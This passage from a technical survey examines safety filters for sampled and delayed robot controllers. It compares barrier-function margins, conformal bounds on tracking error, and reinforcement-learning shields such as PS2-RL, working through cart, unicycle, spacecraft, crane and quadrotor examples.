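The controller keeps a list of the last n commands, which have been issued but have not yet taken effect. At each update, it simulates the machine from the measured state through these commands to predict the state in which the new command will take effect. The filter applies its barrier condition to that state, chooses a command, adds it to the end of the list and drops the oldest entry. Because the predicted state does not depend on the new command, the condition remains linear in that command and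 the optimisation problem is no harder to solve.

For the cart with a 50 ms delay and α = 20, this eliminates the 50% overshoot. If the cart is 10 cm from the wall and the commands on the list will carry it another 4 cm, the filter permits a speed of 20 × 6 cm, or 1.2 m/s, instead of 2 m/s.

Singletary and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe despite the delay if the model is accurate and the underlying filter is safe without the delay. They also assume that the machine stays safe during the first n periods, before any command arrives. The guarantee still holds when the prediction error is bounded, provided that the filter has a margin for that error. The same margin can cover a delay that is not a whole number of periods.

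During the delay, the machine is effectively running without feedback. If a cart moving at 1 m/s travels 10% faster than the model predicts, the prediction is 5 mm out after a 50 ms delay, and no command can correct the error sooner. With prediction, the safety margin can therefore be smaller, because it has to cover only the model's error over the delay instead of all the motion in that time. Prediction also requires a constant delay. If the delay varies between 30 and 70 ms and the filter assumes 50 ms, a cart at 1 m/s can be up to 2 cm from its predicted position.

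In one simulation, a Segway with noisy sensor readings had to stay within 50 cm of its starting point. An ordinary filter kept it within that limit at 40 Hz but failed at 20 Hz, and a 30 ms delay was also enough to make it fail. A version with a margin for sampling and state uncertainty kept the Segway within the limit in all of these cases. The simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from prediction and how much from the margin.

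### Learning the error from data

The methods above require a value for λ or δ, or a limit on the wind. Researchers can calculate these analytically if they know the dynamics. Molnar and colleagues, for example, calculate λ for their controllers by dividing the smallest feedback gain by the largest inertia. Solving a worst-case game gives the tracking error but requires the limits of every disturbance. Manufacturers of commercial arms seldom publish enough information for either approach, so recent studies measure the error instead.

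Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, estimated λ for the built-in velocity controller of a UR5e arm. They recorded how the velocity error of two joints died away in 99 trials and trained a neural network to find a measure of error that shrinks as fast as possible. The rate was 5 per second, with a small allowance ε = 0.0274 for noise. They then added ε to the barrier condition and had the arm move two wrist joints past forbidden regions. These are the smallest values of h, the distance to the nearest region in joint angles:

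| α (per second) | Allowance ε | Smallest h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0274 | 0.0885 |
| 1 | 0.0274 | 0.0417 |
| 2 | 0.0274 | 0.0171 |
| 4 | 0.0274 | 0.0070 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.0011 |
| 20 | 0 | −0.0026 |
| 50 | 0 | −0.0026 |

All the breaches occurred with α above 5, which fits the theorem, but those runs also had no allowance. With the allowance, the filter stops the joints at h = ε/α instead of at zero. For α = 4 that is 0.0069, almost exactly the clearance that Shen and colleagues measured. At α = 10 the same allowance would have moved the stopping point inwards by 0.0027, more than the 0.0011 by which the arm broke the limit. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the slower setting or the allowance prevented breaches in the other runs.

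The network's measure is quadratic in the velocity error, so it decays twice as fast as the error itself. A decay rate of 5 for the measure guarantees a rate of only 2.5 for the error. The theorem by Molnar and colleagues uses the error itself, so its guarantee did not cover the run at α = 4, which is above 2.5, even though that run went well.

Shen and colleagues tested the estimated rate on 499 new trials and concluded, with 99% confidence, that at most 7.39% of trials would violate it. Their formula adds the observed share of violations to a term that depends only on the number of trials:

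bound = observed share + √(ln(100) / 2m)

With m = 499, the second term alone is 6.8%, so the observed share was about 0.6%, or three trials. Under this formula, lowering the bound to 0.1% would require 2.3 million trials with no violations.

Conformal prediction uses the largest tracking error from each of N test runs set aside for this purpose, sorted from smallest to largest. The chance that the largest error in a new run exceeds the k-th smallest of these is at most 1 − k/(N + 1). This holds for any machine and any distribution of errors, provided the runs are exchangeable, meaning that the new run is just as likely as any of the old ones to have the largest error, the smallest, or any other rank.

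Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, use measured tracking error to set the margin by which a planner enlarges its obstacles. For each of 100 random planning problems, they executed ten planned command sequences on the simulated machine and recorded the largest distance between the planned and actual trajectories. For 90% confidence, the margin is the 91st smallest of the 100 distances.

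For a simulated quadrotor flying in random wind with a learned model, every plan with the 90% margin succeeded, compared with about 55% of plans without a margin. The planner found a plan less often with the margin, because larger obstacles leave less room. These machines executed their commands without feedback, so the distances mostly reflect errors in the model. The same procedure would measure tracking error directly if a tracking controller were running.

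The required confidence also determines the minimum number of runs. With 100 runs, the highest confidence available is 100/101, or about 99%. A failure rate of 0.1%, the figure for the air hockey arm, requires at least 999 runs, and with exactly 999 the margin equals the largest error among them.

Two other recent papers also use conformal prediction, one to check plans and the other to test a trained tracking controller. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) predicts a robot's motion with a learned model and surrounds the prediction with a conformal tube. It accepts a plan only if every constraint holds throughout the tube. The calibration uses the largest error over a complete trajectory, so the stated probability covers the whole plan and not each step separately. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) trains the tracking controller itself. It then applies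 conformal prediction to test runs with random starting states and disturbances, to verify that the controlled machine reaches its target and avoids unsafe states.

### When the machine leaves the measured conditions

Natraj and colleagues stress that their probability is an average over planning problems drawn from the same source as the calibration problems, and does not apply to each problem separately. A robot with a 90% guarantee could always succeed in open rooms and always fail in narrow corridors, if one problem in ten is a corridor. If the robot moves to a building of corridors, the guarantee no longer applies.

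Reinforcement learning causes this kind of change by itself. As a policy improves, it moves the robot faster and into new states, so a margin based on errors recorded under an earlier policy may be too small. The guarantee in *JEPA-Shield* explicitly requires that the procedure generating the robot's tasks stay fixed. Engineers should therefore calibrate the margin after training, or recalibrate it as training continues.

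The machine can also change. If the cart picks up a load that doubles its mass and its controller keeps the same gain, its time constant rises from 50 to 100 ms. The limit on α then falls from 5 to 2.5 per second, and a filter still set to 5 lets a cart that starts from rest pass the wall by 4% of its initial distance from it. FaSTrack has a similar weakness because a gust stronger than the assumed limit can push the robot outside its tracking error bound.

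Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, try to keep some guarantee outside the measured conditions. They bound a learned model's error over one step and calculate how far such errors can carry the machine from its plan while a feedback controller corrects it. They give more weight to calibration data from states near the current one. The guaranteed probability falls with distance from the data, at a rate that depends on how quickly the errors change from state to state. The method assumes how quickly they change, and data from familiar states cannot confirm that assumption for unfamiliar ones.

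In one simulation, the model of a car was trained on two separate strips of ground, and the car then drove through the area between them, where its steering had been altered. The model's errors at first exceeded the bound, but the bound grew as the car collected new data, and the errors came back within it. This happened faster when the original data set was small, because the new data then carried more weight. A robot with a lot of old data can therefore be slower to detect a change in conditions.

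The method still did better than planning without a margin. In a related test with altered friction, the car completed all ten runs, while a planner without a margin failed twice and a planner with a fixed margin failed once. A simulated quadrotor succeeded in eight of ten runs, compared with four without a margin. One of its two failures was a numerical problem that did not lead to a collision.

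The formal guarantee weakens quickly during continuous operation, even in familiar conditions. Srinivasan and colleagues allow a 0.67% probability of failure per step and add it to a running total each time the controller replans. After 150 steps, or 19 seconds at the car's 127 ms per plan, the total reaches 100% and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. The simulated cars drove much more safely than this total suggests, because it assumes that failures at different steps never coincide. Still, anyone judging the safety of an air hockey robot that plays all day would have to rely on its record rather than the theorem.

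## How much margin does a sampled controller need?

Engineers usually have to measure tracking error on the machine, but they can calculate the effect of sampling in advance, because it depends only on the model, the available commands and the control period. A filter can then apply a stricter barrier condition at each update, so that the machine stays safe until the next one. Without the stricter condition, the machine may leave the safe set by an amount proportional to the control period, as *Power System CBFs* (2026) proves for barriers of any relative degree.

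Breeden and colleagues compare several such conditions by writing them in one form:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + ν

The filter checks this at each update for the command it is about to hold. Breeden and colleagues call ν the controller margin. It has the same units as dh/dt, so for a cart approaching a wall it is a speed.

The controller margin also keeps the machine away from the edge of the safe set. The ordinary condition lets h fall all the way to zero. With the margin, h may fall only while α(h) is greater than ν. For the linear form α(h) = αh, the filter therefore stops letting the machine approach its limit at

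h = ν/α

This is the physical margin, δ. If ν varies from state to state, δ is the largest value of h at which this happens. The controller margin determines how strongly the filter must correct a command, and the physical margin determines how much of the safe set the machine loses.

### The Lipschitz bound

If dh/dt + α(h) is at least ν when the controller updates its command, the ordinary barrier condition holds until the next update, provided that the sum cannot drop by more than ν in that time. Finding a large enough ν requires knowing how far the state can move between updates and how quickly the sum changes with the state.

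If the state moves at a speed of at most B, it gets no further than BT in one period. A Lipschitz constant is the most that a function's value can change per unit of change in its input. Let l be the sum of three of these constants: one for the effect of the drift on h, one for the effect of the command (multiplied by the largest command), and one for α(h). The margin is then

ν = l B T

In the cart example, speed commands go up to 1 m/s and α is 2 per second. While the cart holds a command, dh/dt stays constant, so only α(h) contributes to l, which is 2. At 50 Hz, ν is 4 cm/s and the physical margin is 2 cm, so the cart stops that far short of the wall.

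But this cart needed no margin, since its αT is only 0.04. The Lipschitz bound is so conservative because it enforces the ordinary barrier condition at every moment, even though the cart can safely violate that condition between updates.

Despite this, the Lipschitz bound remains common, probably because it requires only a few constants. *Courteous MPC for Autonomous Driving with CBF-inspired Risk Assessment* (2024) uses it for automated cars. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) extends the approach to teams of robots and to constraints in which h is a matrix. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) use it for a robot that moves among pedestrians and add another margin for wrong predictions of what people will do. They fit a model to data to set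 the size of this second margin, which widens when the people nearby are hard to predict.

The upward push that Bahati and colleagues add to the command does not improve on the Lipschitz margin for the cart. The smallest push their theorem allows at 50 Hz is 4 cm/s, the same as that margin, so the cart again stops 2 cm short. They also propose an event-triggered controller with no fixed control period, which monitors the barrier condition and updates the command only when the condition is about to fail. This works without knowing the constants, but it requires measuring the state continuously, which on a digital computer means running another fast loop.

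### The second-derivative condition

A filter only has to keep h from becoming negative, so the barrier condition can fail between updates. Breeden and colleagues therefore start from the discrete-time condition on h at the next update, approximate h over the period by a straight line, and add a margin for the approximation error.

While the machine holds a command, h can fall below that straight line only by curving downwards. Let η be the largest downward curvature, meaning the largest value of −d²h/dt² over all the states that the machine can reach within the period and all available commands. If h never curves downwards, η is zero. The condition is

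dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T) h + Tη/2, with γ above 0 and at most 1

The proof takes only a few lines. Let h₀ be the value of h at the update and τ the time since then. In that time, dh/dt can drop by at most ητ, so

h(τ) ≥ h₀ + τ dh/dt − ητ²/2

where dh/dt is the rate at the update. The condition sets a minimum for this rate. Putting that minimum in gives

h(τ) ≥ (1 − γτ/T) h₀ + (η/2) τ (T − τ)

Since τ lies between 0 and T and γ is at most 1, neither term can be negative. The machine is therefore safe for the whole period, including at the next update, so the same argument applies to the following period.

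The condition also rules out the earlier breach between samples, in which a cart 1 cm from the wall was moving toward it at 0.5 m/s. With T = 0.1 s and γ = 1, the first term alone limits a cart at that distance to 0.1 m/s.

For the cart with speed commands, h does not curve and η is zero, so the cart can go right up to the wall. Setting α = γ/T turns the limit γ ≤ 1 into the earlier rule αT ≤ 1.

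### Why the second-derivative margin shrinks faster

Breeden and colleagues prove that Tη/2 is never more than half the Lipschitz margin. The physical margin improves much more. To obtain it, one divides the controller margin by α, which is now γ/T:

δ = T²η / (2γ)

Halving the control period therefore cuts this physical margin to a quarter but only halves the Lipschitz margin. Making α steeper in the Lipschitz condition does not help in the same way, because l includes α, so a steeper α also raises ν. If h is a distance, the physical margin is always at least the distance the machine can cover in one period.

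Now take the point that moves at 1 m/s and has to stay inside a circle with a radius of 1 m. Let r be its distance from the centre and choose

h = (1 − r²)/2

which, close to the circle, is almost exactly the distance to it. Between updates the point moves in a straight line at constant speed, so d²h/dt² is −1 and η is 1. With γ = 1, the physical margin is T²/2, or 0.2 mm at 50 Hz. Inside this band, the filter no longer lets the point head outwards.

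The band cannot be any narrower, because a point moving along the tangent drifts outwards by 0.2 mm in one period. If it starts at the inner edge of the band, it ends the period exactly on the circle.

These are the widths of the band under both conditions:

| Control frequency | Lipschitz, α = 2 per second | Lipschitz, steepest α | Second derivative, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | 16 cm | 11 cm | 5 mm |
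| 50 Hz | 3 cm | 2 cm | 0.2 mm |
| 1,000 Hz | 1.5 mm | 1 mm | 0.0005 mm |

The last column has a hidden cost. With γ = 1, α is 50 per second at 50 Hz and 1,000 per second at 1,000 Hz, so the filter lets the machine approach its limit fast and brake very late. A machine with lag cannot do this. For the cart, a lag of 50 ms limits α to 5 per second. If the designer fixes α at that value, the physical margin becomes

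δ = Tη / (2α)

For the point in the circle, the band is 2 mm at 50 Hz and 0.1 mm at 1,000 Hz, so it shrinks only in proportion to T. It can shrink with T², as in the formula for δ, only if the machine can follow a filter that gets steeper as T decreases.

Even 2 mm is small compared with typical tracking errors. A machine moving at 1 m/s with a lag of 50 ms runs 5 cm behind its commanded position, and a margin sized only for sampling would not cover that.

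### A unicycle, a spacecraft and a narrow corridor

Breeden and colleagues tested the conditions on two simulated machines. One was a unicycle, a robot that drives forwards and steers, with a top speed of 5 units per second. It had to reach a target on the far side of a round obstacle. The other was a spacecraft that had to turn an instrument to a new direction without pointing it within 36° of a fixed object such as the sun.

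For each condition, they calculated the smallest physical margin that any choice of α allows, using constants that hold across the whole safe set. The values are in units of h:

| Control period | Unicycle, Lipschitz | Unicycle, second derivative | Spacecraft, Lipschitz | Spacecraft, second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.54 | 0.013 | 2.0 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 s | 0.054 | 0.00013 | 0.20 | 0.00013 |
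| 0.001 s | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 | 0.020 | 0.0000013 |

With a sampling period of 0.1 s, the unicycle's Lipschitz margin is close to 0.5, the distance the robot covers in one period at top speed. An older version of the Lipschitz bound assumes that the state can diverge exponentially during the period, and gives the unicycle a physical margin of about 10⁴² units at 0.1 s and 420 units at 0.01 s. It becomes usable only at 0.001 s, where the margin is 0.010.

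The simulations used only the 0.1 s period. For the Lipschitz condition, α was 1 per second, which makes the margins much wider than the smallest possible. The unicycle's margin was 570 units for an obstacle with a radius of 10, and the robot turned away from its target.

The spacecraft's Lipschitz margin was 2.9, but its h at rest is at most 1.81, reached when the instrument points directly away from the sun. The condition therefore left no direction in which the spacecraft could come to rest, and it drifted away from its target.

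A controller can use a smaller margin if it recalculates the margin at each update, considering only the states that the machine can reach before the next one. This calculation has to finish within the control period. Breeden and colleagues could work out the reachable states exactly for the unicycle, but this was too hard for the spacecraft, so they used a ball large enough to contain all of them. With constants calculated locally in this way, the Lipschitz condition worked for the spacecraft but still turned the unicycle away.

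They also tested an intermediate condition, in which the largest drop in dh/dt + α(h) is calculated directly, without Lipschitz constants. Under this condition, the unicycle got round the obstacle. When they added a second obstacle, leaving a corridor 0.3 units wide, the unicycle stopped in front of the corridor under the intermediate condition, even with local margins, but passed through under the second-derivative condition. A physical margin of 0.013 on each side takes up less than a tenth of the corridor's width.

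The spacecraft runs show why the two kinds of margin are worth distinguishing. With constants for the whole safe set, the second-derivative condition had a larger controller margin than the local versions of the other two conditions. But its physical margin was about ten times smaller, so the spacecraft came closer to the edge of the safe set.

### When the margin leaves no feasible action

At the edge of the safe set, a condition with a margin requires h to rise at a rate of at least ν. Some machines cannot do this everywhere. Breeden and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the filter always to find a command. Suppose that at every safe state some available command achieves

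dh/dt ≥ −Γh + m

where Γ and m are positive constants. If η is the largest downward curvature anywhere in the safe set, the second-derivative condition has a solution at every safe state as long as

T ≤ γ/Γ and T ≤ 2m/η

If the point in the circle can choose any velocity up to 1 m/s, Γ = 2 and m = 1 are suitable constants. With γ = 1, any control period up to 0.5 s is therefore acceptable.

The true limit on the period in this example is 1 s. With a longer period, the filter rejects every command at the centre of the circle, even standing still, which is safe, because η covers every available command. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, point out that the filter needs its margin before it chooses a command, so the margin has to allow for the worst one. Like FaSTrack's error bound, such a margin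 holds for any policy, but it can rule out harmless commands.

States where the command cannot change h cause more trouble. For the earlier cart on a track, with h = 1 − p² − 2v² and acceleration of up to 1 m/s² in either direction, η is 6. At 50 Hz and with γ = 1, the physical margin is 0.0012 in units of h, or 0.6 mm at the ends of the track.

If the cart stands still 0.6 mm from the left end, the condition holds for every command, including −1 m/s². The cart may therefore accelerate outwards for one period, after which h is almost zero. The margin has prevented a breach, since without it the cart could have done the same from the end of the track. But the cart is now moving outwards at 2 cm/s, and the condition requires it to accelerate inwards at 1.25 m/s², which is more than it can manage. The filter therefore has no solution and the guarantee no longer holds, even though a filter without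 the margin can permit every command at such states.

Chaubey and colleagues reduce this risk by computing the barrier function together with a controller that respects the actuator limits. This gives a minimum α, below which the filter could require a slower approach than that controller can deliver. The control period T limits α to at most 1/T. The designer chooses α between these limits, and if the minimum is above the maximum, the period is too long.

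Even then, they cannot prove that the filter will find a command at every update. At the edge of the safe set, αh is zero, so the controller must be able to push the machine inwards at a rate of at least ν, and they found no straightforward way to get a tight guarantee of that. But in closed-loop tests with models of a turning vehicle and a planar multirotor, the filter found a safe command every time.

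### Zero-order barriers

Both of Breeden and colleagues' main conditions restrict dh/dt, so the command has to appear in dh/dt. The zero-order barrier of Tan and colleagues avoids derivatives altogether by adding a buffer b to the discrete-time condition:

h(x_next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x) + b

If s is the largest slope of h and B is the top speed of the state, h can change by at most sBT within a period of length T. Since h is at least b at the next update, a margin b of at least sBT ensures that h is never negative during the period.

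This works for any relative degree, and also for limits on the command itself. In one simulation, a wheeled robot had to cross hilly ground without tipping over. Whether it tips depends on the slope and on its speed multiplied by its turning rate. Speed and turning rate are both commands, so h depends directly on the command. The filtered controller stayed within the rollover limit, which the original controller had broken.

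Like the Lipschitz margin, the buffer shrinks only in proportion to T. For the point in the circle at 50 Hz, it is 2 cm, a hundred times the second-derivative margin. The filter also needs an accurate prediction of the next state. Tan and colleagues enlarge the buffer by a bound on the prediction error.

In their other simulation, a cart with acceleration commands approached a limit 10 m away at 2 m/s, with a control period of 0.1 s. They set b to 0.01 m, although their formula requires at least 0.2 m at that speed. The cart still stayed within the limit. With accelerations of up to 10 m/s², h can dip by at most 0.0125 m between two updates. A buffer of that size would be enough for this cart, so the formula requires at least 16 times as much as necessary.

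A buffer cannot make up for looking only one period ahead. Suppose this cart is 20 cm from the limit at 2 m/s, with γ = 1 and b = 1 cm. Braking at only 2 m/s² satisfies the condition, because the cart will be exactly 1 cm from the limit at the next update. But it will still be moving at 1.8 m/s and will need 16 cm to stop, even with full braking. A smaller γ makes the filter act earlier. With γ = 0.1, it starts to slow the cart about 2 m before the limit. The definition requires a suitable command to exist at every state, which would rule out cases like this one, but the designer has to check that the requirement holds for the chosen h and γ.

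### A buffer for a swaying crane

Daş and colleagues extended the zero-order barrier to machines whose models are inaccurate. Their buffer covers the difference between the predicted h at the next update and the lowest h the real machine might reach before then, so it accounts for disturbances and model errors as well as sampling.

Calculating this buffer exactly would require knowing the disturbance and the next command, so Daş and colleagues estimate it at each update. They assume a maximum error in the measured state and sample possible states within that range. They then simulate each one over the coming period using the previous command, and take the largest shortfall in h as the buffer. The buffer can therefore grow when the crane is in a delicate position and shrink otherwise. However, the samples can miss the worst case, and the new command may differ from the previous one, so the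 theorem's full guarantee does not apply to the estimate.

They tested the method on a laboratory crane with a boom about 2.4 m long. It had to lower a tube 4 cm wide into a 5 cm opening with a funnel 15 cm across. The crane and the target stood on a platform that moved 5 cm to either side once a second, to imitate a ship at sea. In simulation they assumed the tube's position could be off by up to 3 cm, much more than the half centimetre of clearance on each side.

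The crane broke the safety condition in simulation and on the hardware when its controller used the plain constraint h ≥ 0. With the robust barrier, it kept h positive and still inserted the tube. But the plain version lacked both the buffer and the gradual limit on how fast h may fall, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the buffer contributed. Daş and colleagues plot individual runs and do not count violations over many trials.

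### Sampling-aware barriers

Liu, Xiao and Belta kept the second-derivative approach and extended it to higher relative degrees. For the cart with acceleration commands, their sampling-aware condition applies the margin to the barrier h₁ = αd − v from the first section:

dh₁/dt ≥ −(γ/T) h₁ + MT/2, with γ = 1 − e^(−αT)

Here M is the largest curvature of h₁ in either direction, so it can be larger than η. The formula for γ comes from the value h₁ would have after one period if it decayed as fast as the continuous condition allows. This γ is always below 1, so the designer can make α as steep as they like.

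With α = 2 and accelerations of up to 1 m/s², M is 2. At 50 Hz, the margin makes the cart stop about 5 mm from the wall. A straight wall again doesn't need this margin, because the limit on the control period in *Control-Aware Separating Hyperplanes for Control Barrier Functions in Planar Navigation* is enough. The margin of Liu, Xiao and Belta is for curved boundaries and changing directions, where no such simple limit exists.

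Finding M requires the second derivatives of the barrier and bounds on how the dynamics change near the current state. To save time, the method evaluates the curvature at three to five points in each period and adds an allowance for how it may vary between them.

In the main simulation, a unicycle robot with a control period of 0.1 s had to drive round an obstacle and reach a target area within 5 seconds, starting from each of four headings. With an ordinary high-order barrier, the robot cut into the obstacle when it started pointing straight at the obstacle or 15° to the side. With the sampling-aware condition there were no breaches, but the optimisation problem became infeasible at all four headings. The method had tightened both the obstacle constraint and the deadline for reaching the target. The obstacle constraint became too strict in two cases, and the deadline did in the other two.

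When no command within the actuator limits satisfies the filter's condition, the filter can relax it by raising γ, up to a maximum of 1, while leaving the margin MT/2 unchanged. The safety guarantee still holds because the proof works for any γ up to 1. The relaxed filter avoided the obstacle and reached the target from all four headings. In a longer task, it took the robot past three obstacles to three targets in 22 seconds without breaking a constraint. Relaxation cannot help if no command within the actuator limits satisfies the condition even at γ = 1.

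## Which shields cover the whole motion, and what do they assume?

A margin makes the safety condition at one control update strict enough that the system stays safe until the next. A shield can instead predict the motion a command would cause and reject the command if the predicted motion is unsafe. The protection then depends on how far ahead the shield predicts and whether it checks every moment or only the control updates.

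### Trying commands in a simulator

A barrier filter needs the functions f and g of the machine's model. Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, need only a simulator that takes a state and a command and returns the state one control period later. Their shield accepts a command if

h(x_next) ≥ min(h(x) + η, 0)

If the machine is in the safe set, this only requires it to be there at the next update. If it is outside, h must rise by at least η in every period until the machine returns.

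One period is too short a prediction for a cart that needs a second to brake, so h has to take speed into account. For a cart at distance d from a wall, moving towards it at speed v, a suitable function is

h = d − kv − σ

where k is a time and σ is a margin. The margin must be larger than the distance the machine can cover in one period, and k must satisfy

k ≥ (v_max + η₀/T) / a

Here v_max is the top speed, a is the smaller of the machine's braking and acceleration limits, and η₀ sets how quickly the machine must recover from a breach. Zhao and colleagues prove that an acceptable command then exists at every state.

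Suppose the cart has a top speed of 1 m/s, can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s², and never needs to recover, so η₀ is zero. Then k is at least 1 second, and σ is just over 2 cm at 50 Hz. At 1 m/s the cart must stay about 1.02 m from the wall, although it can stop in 50 cm. The theorem only covers the updates, but this margin also protects the cart between them, because an approaching cart is always further from the wall than it can travel in one period.

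The proof applies to robots moving in a plane among round obstacles, with at most one obstacle close enough to matter at a time. It also requires a control period shorter than about 195 ms for a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s, accelerations of up to 1 m/s² and a turning rate of up to 1 radian per second.

If the policy's command fails the check, the shield searches for a nearby one that passes. It starts from the rejected command and moves away in several random directions, doubling its step each time until it finds a safe command. It then narrows down where the safe commands begin in each direction and picks the one closest to the rejected command. If no direction leads to a safe command, the shield searches a grid of all commands, which is slower but always finds one if the theorem's assumptions hold.

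A small experiment shows why the shield must simulate the whole control period. A simulated robot that accepted speed and turning commands every 10 ms started on course for an obstacle. The safety function h depended on how far the robot's straight-line path would pass from the obstacle's centre. One version of the shield simulated each command for the full 10 ms and steadily raised h until the robot was no longer on course for the obstacle. The other simulated only the first 0.01 ms, which is nearly the same as using the continuous-time rule. With this version, h suddenly became strongly negative between the 50th and 60th updates, because the shield had accepted a command that looked safe over the first 0.01 ms but became unsafe while the robot was still executing it. The robot had not necessarily hit anything, since h measures where it is heading.

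The main tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. Zhao and colleagues combined the shield with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. They compared it with two methods that only limit the expected cost, and with a safety layer that corrects each action using a learned linear model of the cost. These are the results for the two tasks with four larger hazards, as percentages of the values for PPO without protection:

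| Method | Return, reaching a goal | Cost rate, reaching a goal | Return, pushing a box | Cost rate, pushing a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with an adjustable penalty | 95% | 65% | 72% | 75% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 93% | 30% | 76% | 39% |
| PPO with a learned linear safety layer | 104% | 106% | 91% | 121% |
| PPO with the implicit safe set shield | 90% | 0% | 73% | 0% |

The shield had no violations in any of the eight tasks. All the other methods broke the limits, including the two that cap expected cost, even with the cap set to zero. The learned safety layer was no safer than PPO alone on these two tasks. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its linear approximation being too crude for the simulator's dynamics.

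However, the shield tested its commands in the same simulator that ran the task, then restored the earlier state. Its predictions were therefore perfect and included every effect between the command and the motion. On a real robot, the simulator would only approximate the robot, and an error in the predicted state could use up the margin.

The simulations are also slow. A search in 10 directions took 76 ms for a robot with two commands. For a four-legged robot with 12 commands and 80 state variables, a search in 20 directions took 461 ms, or 23 control periods at 50 Hz. The search is needed only when the policy's own command is unsafe. A computer can try the directions in parallel, but the simulator takes up about 98% of the time.

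### Keeping a way back

The cart that braked one period late stayed in the safe set for about 40 updates after a breach had become unavoidable. A shield can prevent such breaches by allowing only states from which a backup policy can still bring the machine to safety.

A backup control barrier function makes this test part of an ordinary barrier filter. The designer chooses a backup policy and a small base set in which a simple controller can provably keep the machine, such as a region around a hovering position. At each update, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state x over a fixed horizon. The new barrier, h_b(x), is the smallest value of h along this trajectory, or the value of the base set's own barrier at the trajectory's end if that is smaller.

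If the cart's backup policy is to brake at 1 m/s² until it stops, its smallest distance from the wall will be

h_b = d − v²/2

Let u be the cart's acceleration towards the wall. The barrier condition then becomes

u ≤ α(d − v²/2)/v − 1

The filter in the first section had no solution at 1 m from the wall and 1.4 m/s. In the same state, the backup barrier with α = 4 requires the cart to brake at only 0.94 m/s². When h_b reaches zero, the condition requires exactly full braking. As long as h_b is not negative, the backup policy's command satisfies the condition, so the filter has a solution within the actuator limits.

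Backup policies written by hand are often poor, and the filter then allows only a small part of the states that are actually safe. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* therefore trains the backup policy, using a method called PS2-RL. The policy receives a reward of βᴺ if it reaches the base set in N steps without a breach, and nothing otherwise. Since β is less than 1, a quicker return earns a larger reward. The trained policy doesn't need a safety proof, because the filter simulates it at every update. If it recovers poorly, the filter allows fewer states.

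In the second phase, PS2-RL freezes the backup policy and trains another policy for the task. A projection layer at the end of this policy's network solves the filter's quadratic program, and the learning algorithm accounts for this layer when it updates the network.

The paper tests the method on two simulated machines whose target paths deliberately cross the limits. One is a robot that has to stay within 1.8 m of the middle of a lane while following a path that swings 2.5 m to either side. The other is a quadrotor with ten state variables that has to fly a vertical loop under a 3 m ceiling, although the top of the loop is at 3.5 m. For each method, ten trained policies flew or drove 1,000 episodes each:

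| Method | Lateral error, lane | Safe episodes, lane | Position error, quadrotor | Safe episodes, quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-written backup | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| CBF-RL, with its filter on | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
| Large penalty, no shield | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |

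Any robot that stays in the lane has a lateral error of at least 0.35 m on this path, so an error of 0.53 m leaves fairly little room for improvement. On the quadrotor, the learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the test states and the hand-written one from 60%. Close to the ceiling, these figures fell to 69% and 36%.

CBF-RL, Yang and colleagues' method of training with a barrier filter, did badly on the quadrotor because its barrier condition contained only the thrust. The rotation rates appear only in higher derivatives of the height, so the filter could not use them to avoid the ceiling. The PS2-RL filter can use all four commands because it uses a backup trajectory, and the present rotation rates affect the height later in that trajectory.

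Model predictive shielding accepts the policy's command if a recovery policy can bring the machine back from the resulting state, and otherwise switches completely to the recovery policy. The PS2-RL paper gives chattering between the two policies as the suspected cause of this method's breaches in the lane. The starting states may also have contributed. Each was chosen because PS2-RL's backup policy could recover from it, and the recovery policy in model predictive shielding might not have been able to.

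The projection layer is still needed after training. With the layer removed from the best policy, the quadrotor broke through the ceiling in every episode, by 49 cm on average. Adding the layer to a policy trained without it gave 100% safety, but training with the layer made the tracking errors 41 to 45% smaller.

### Was the control rate "sufficiently fast"?

The paper assumes smooth dynamics and a "sufficiently fast" control rate so that its guarantee also covers the time between updates. But its proof relies on a continuous-time theorem, so the guarantee at the updates depends on this assumption too.

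The lane robot ran at 20 Hz and the quadrotor at 50 Hz. The paper does not calculate whether these rates are fast enough. The layer has no margin for sampling, unlike one of the filters Singletary and colleagues tested. The 100% in the table is also based only on breaches at the control updates.

The earlier formulas suggest that the rates were adequate in practice. Both machines used α = 4 per second for their limits, so αT was 0.2 for the lane robot and 0.08 for the quadrotor, well below the limit of 1 for the cart with speed commands. The comparison is rough because both machines have more complicated dynamics than the cart.

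A breach between two safe updates can be at most aT²/8, where T is the time between updates and a is the largest upward acceleration of h. The quadrotor's thrust can reach four times its weight. When thrust and gravity both act straight down, a is 49 m/s², so a breach of the ceiling between updates can be at most 2.5 mm. For the lane robot at up to 12 m/s, the limit is about 4 mm. The experiments therefore cannot have missed a large breach, but "100% safe" does not rule out breaches of a few millimetres.

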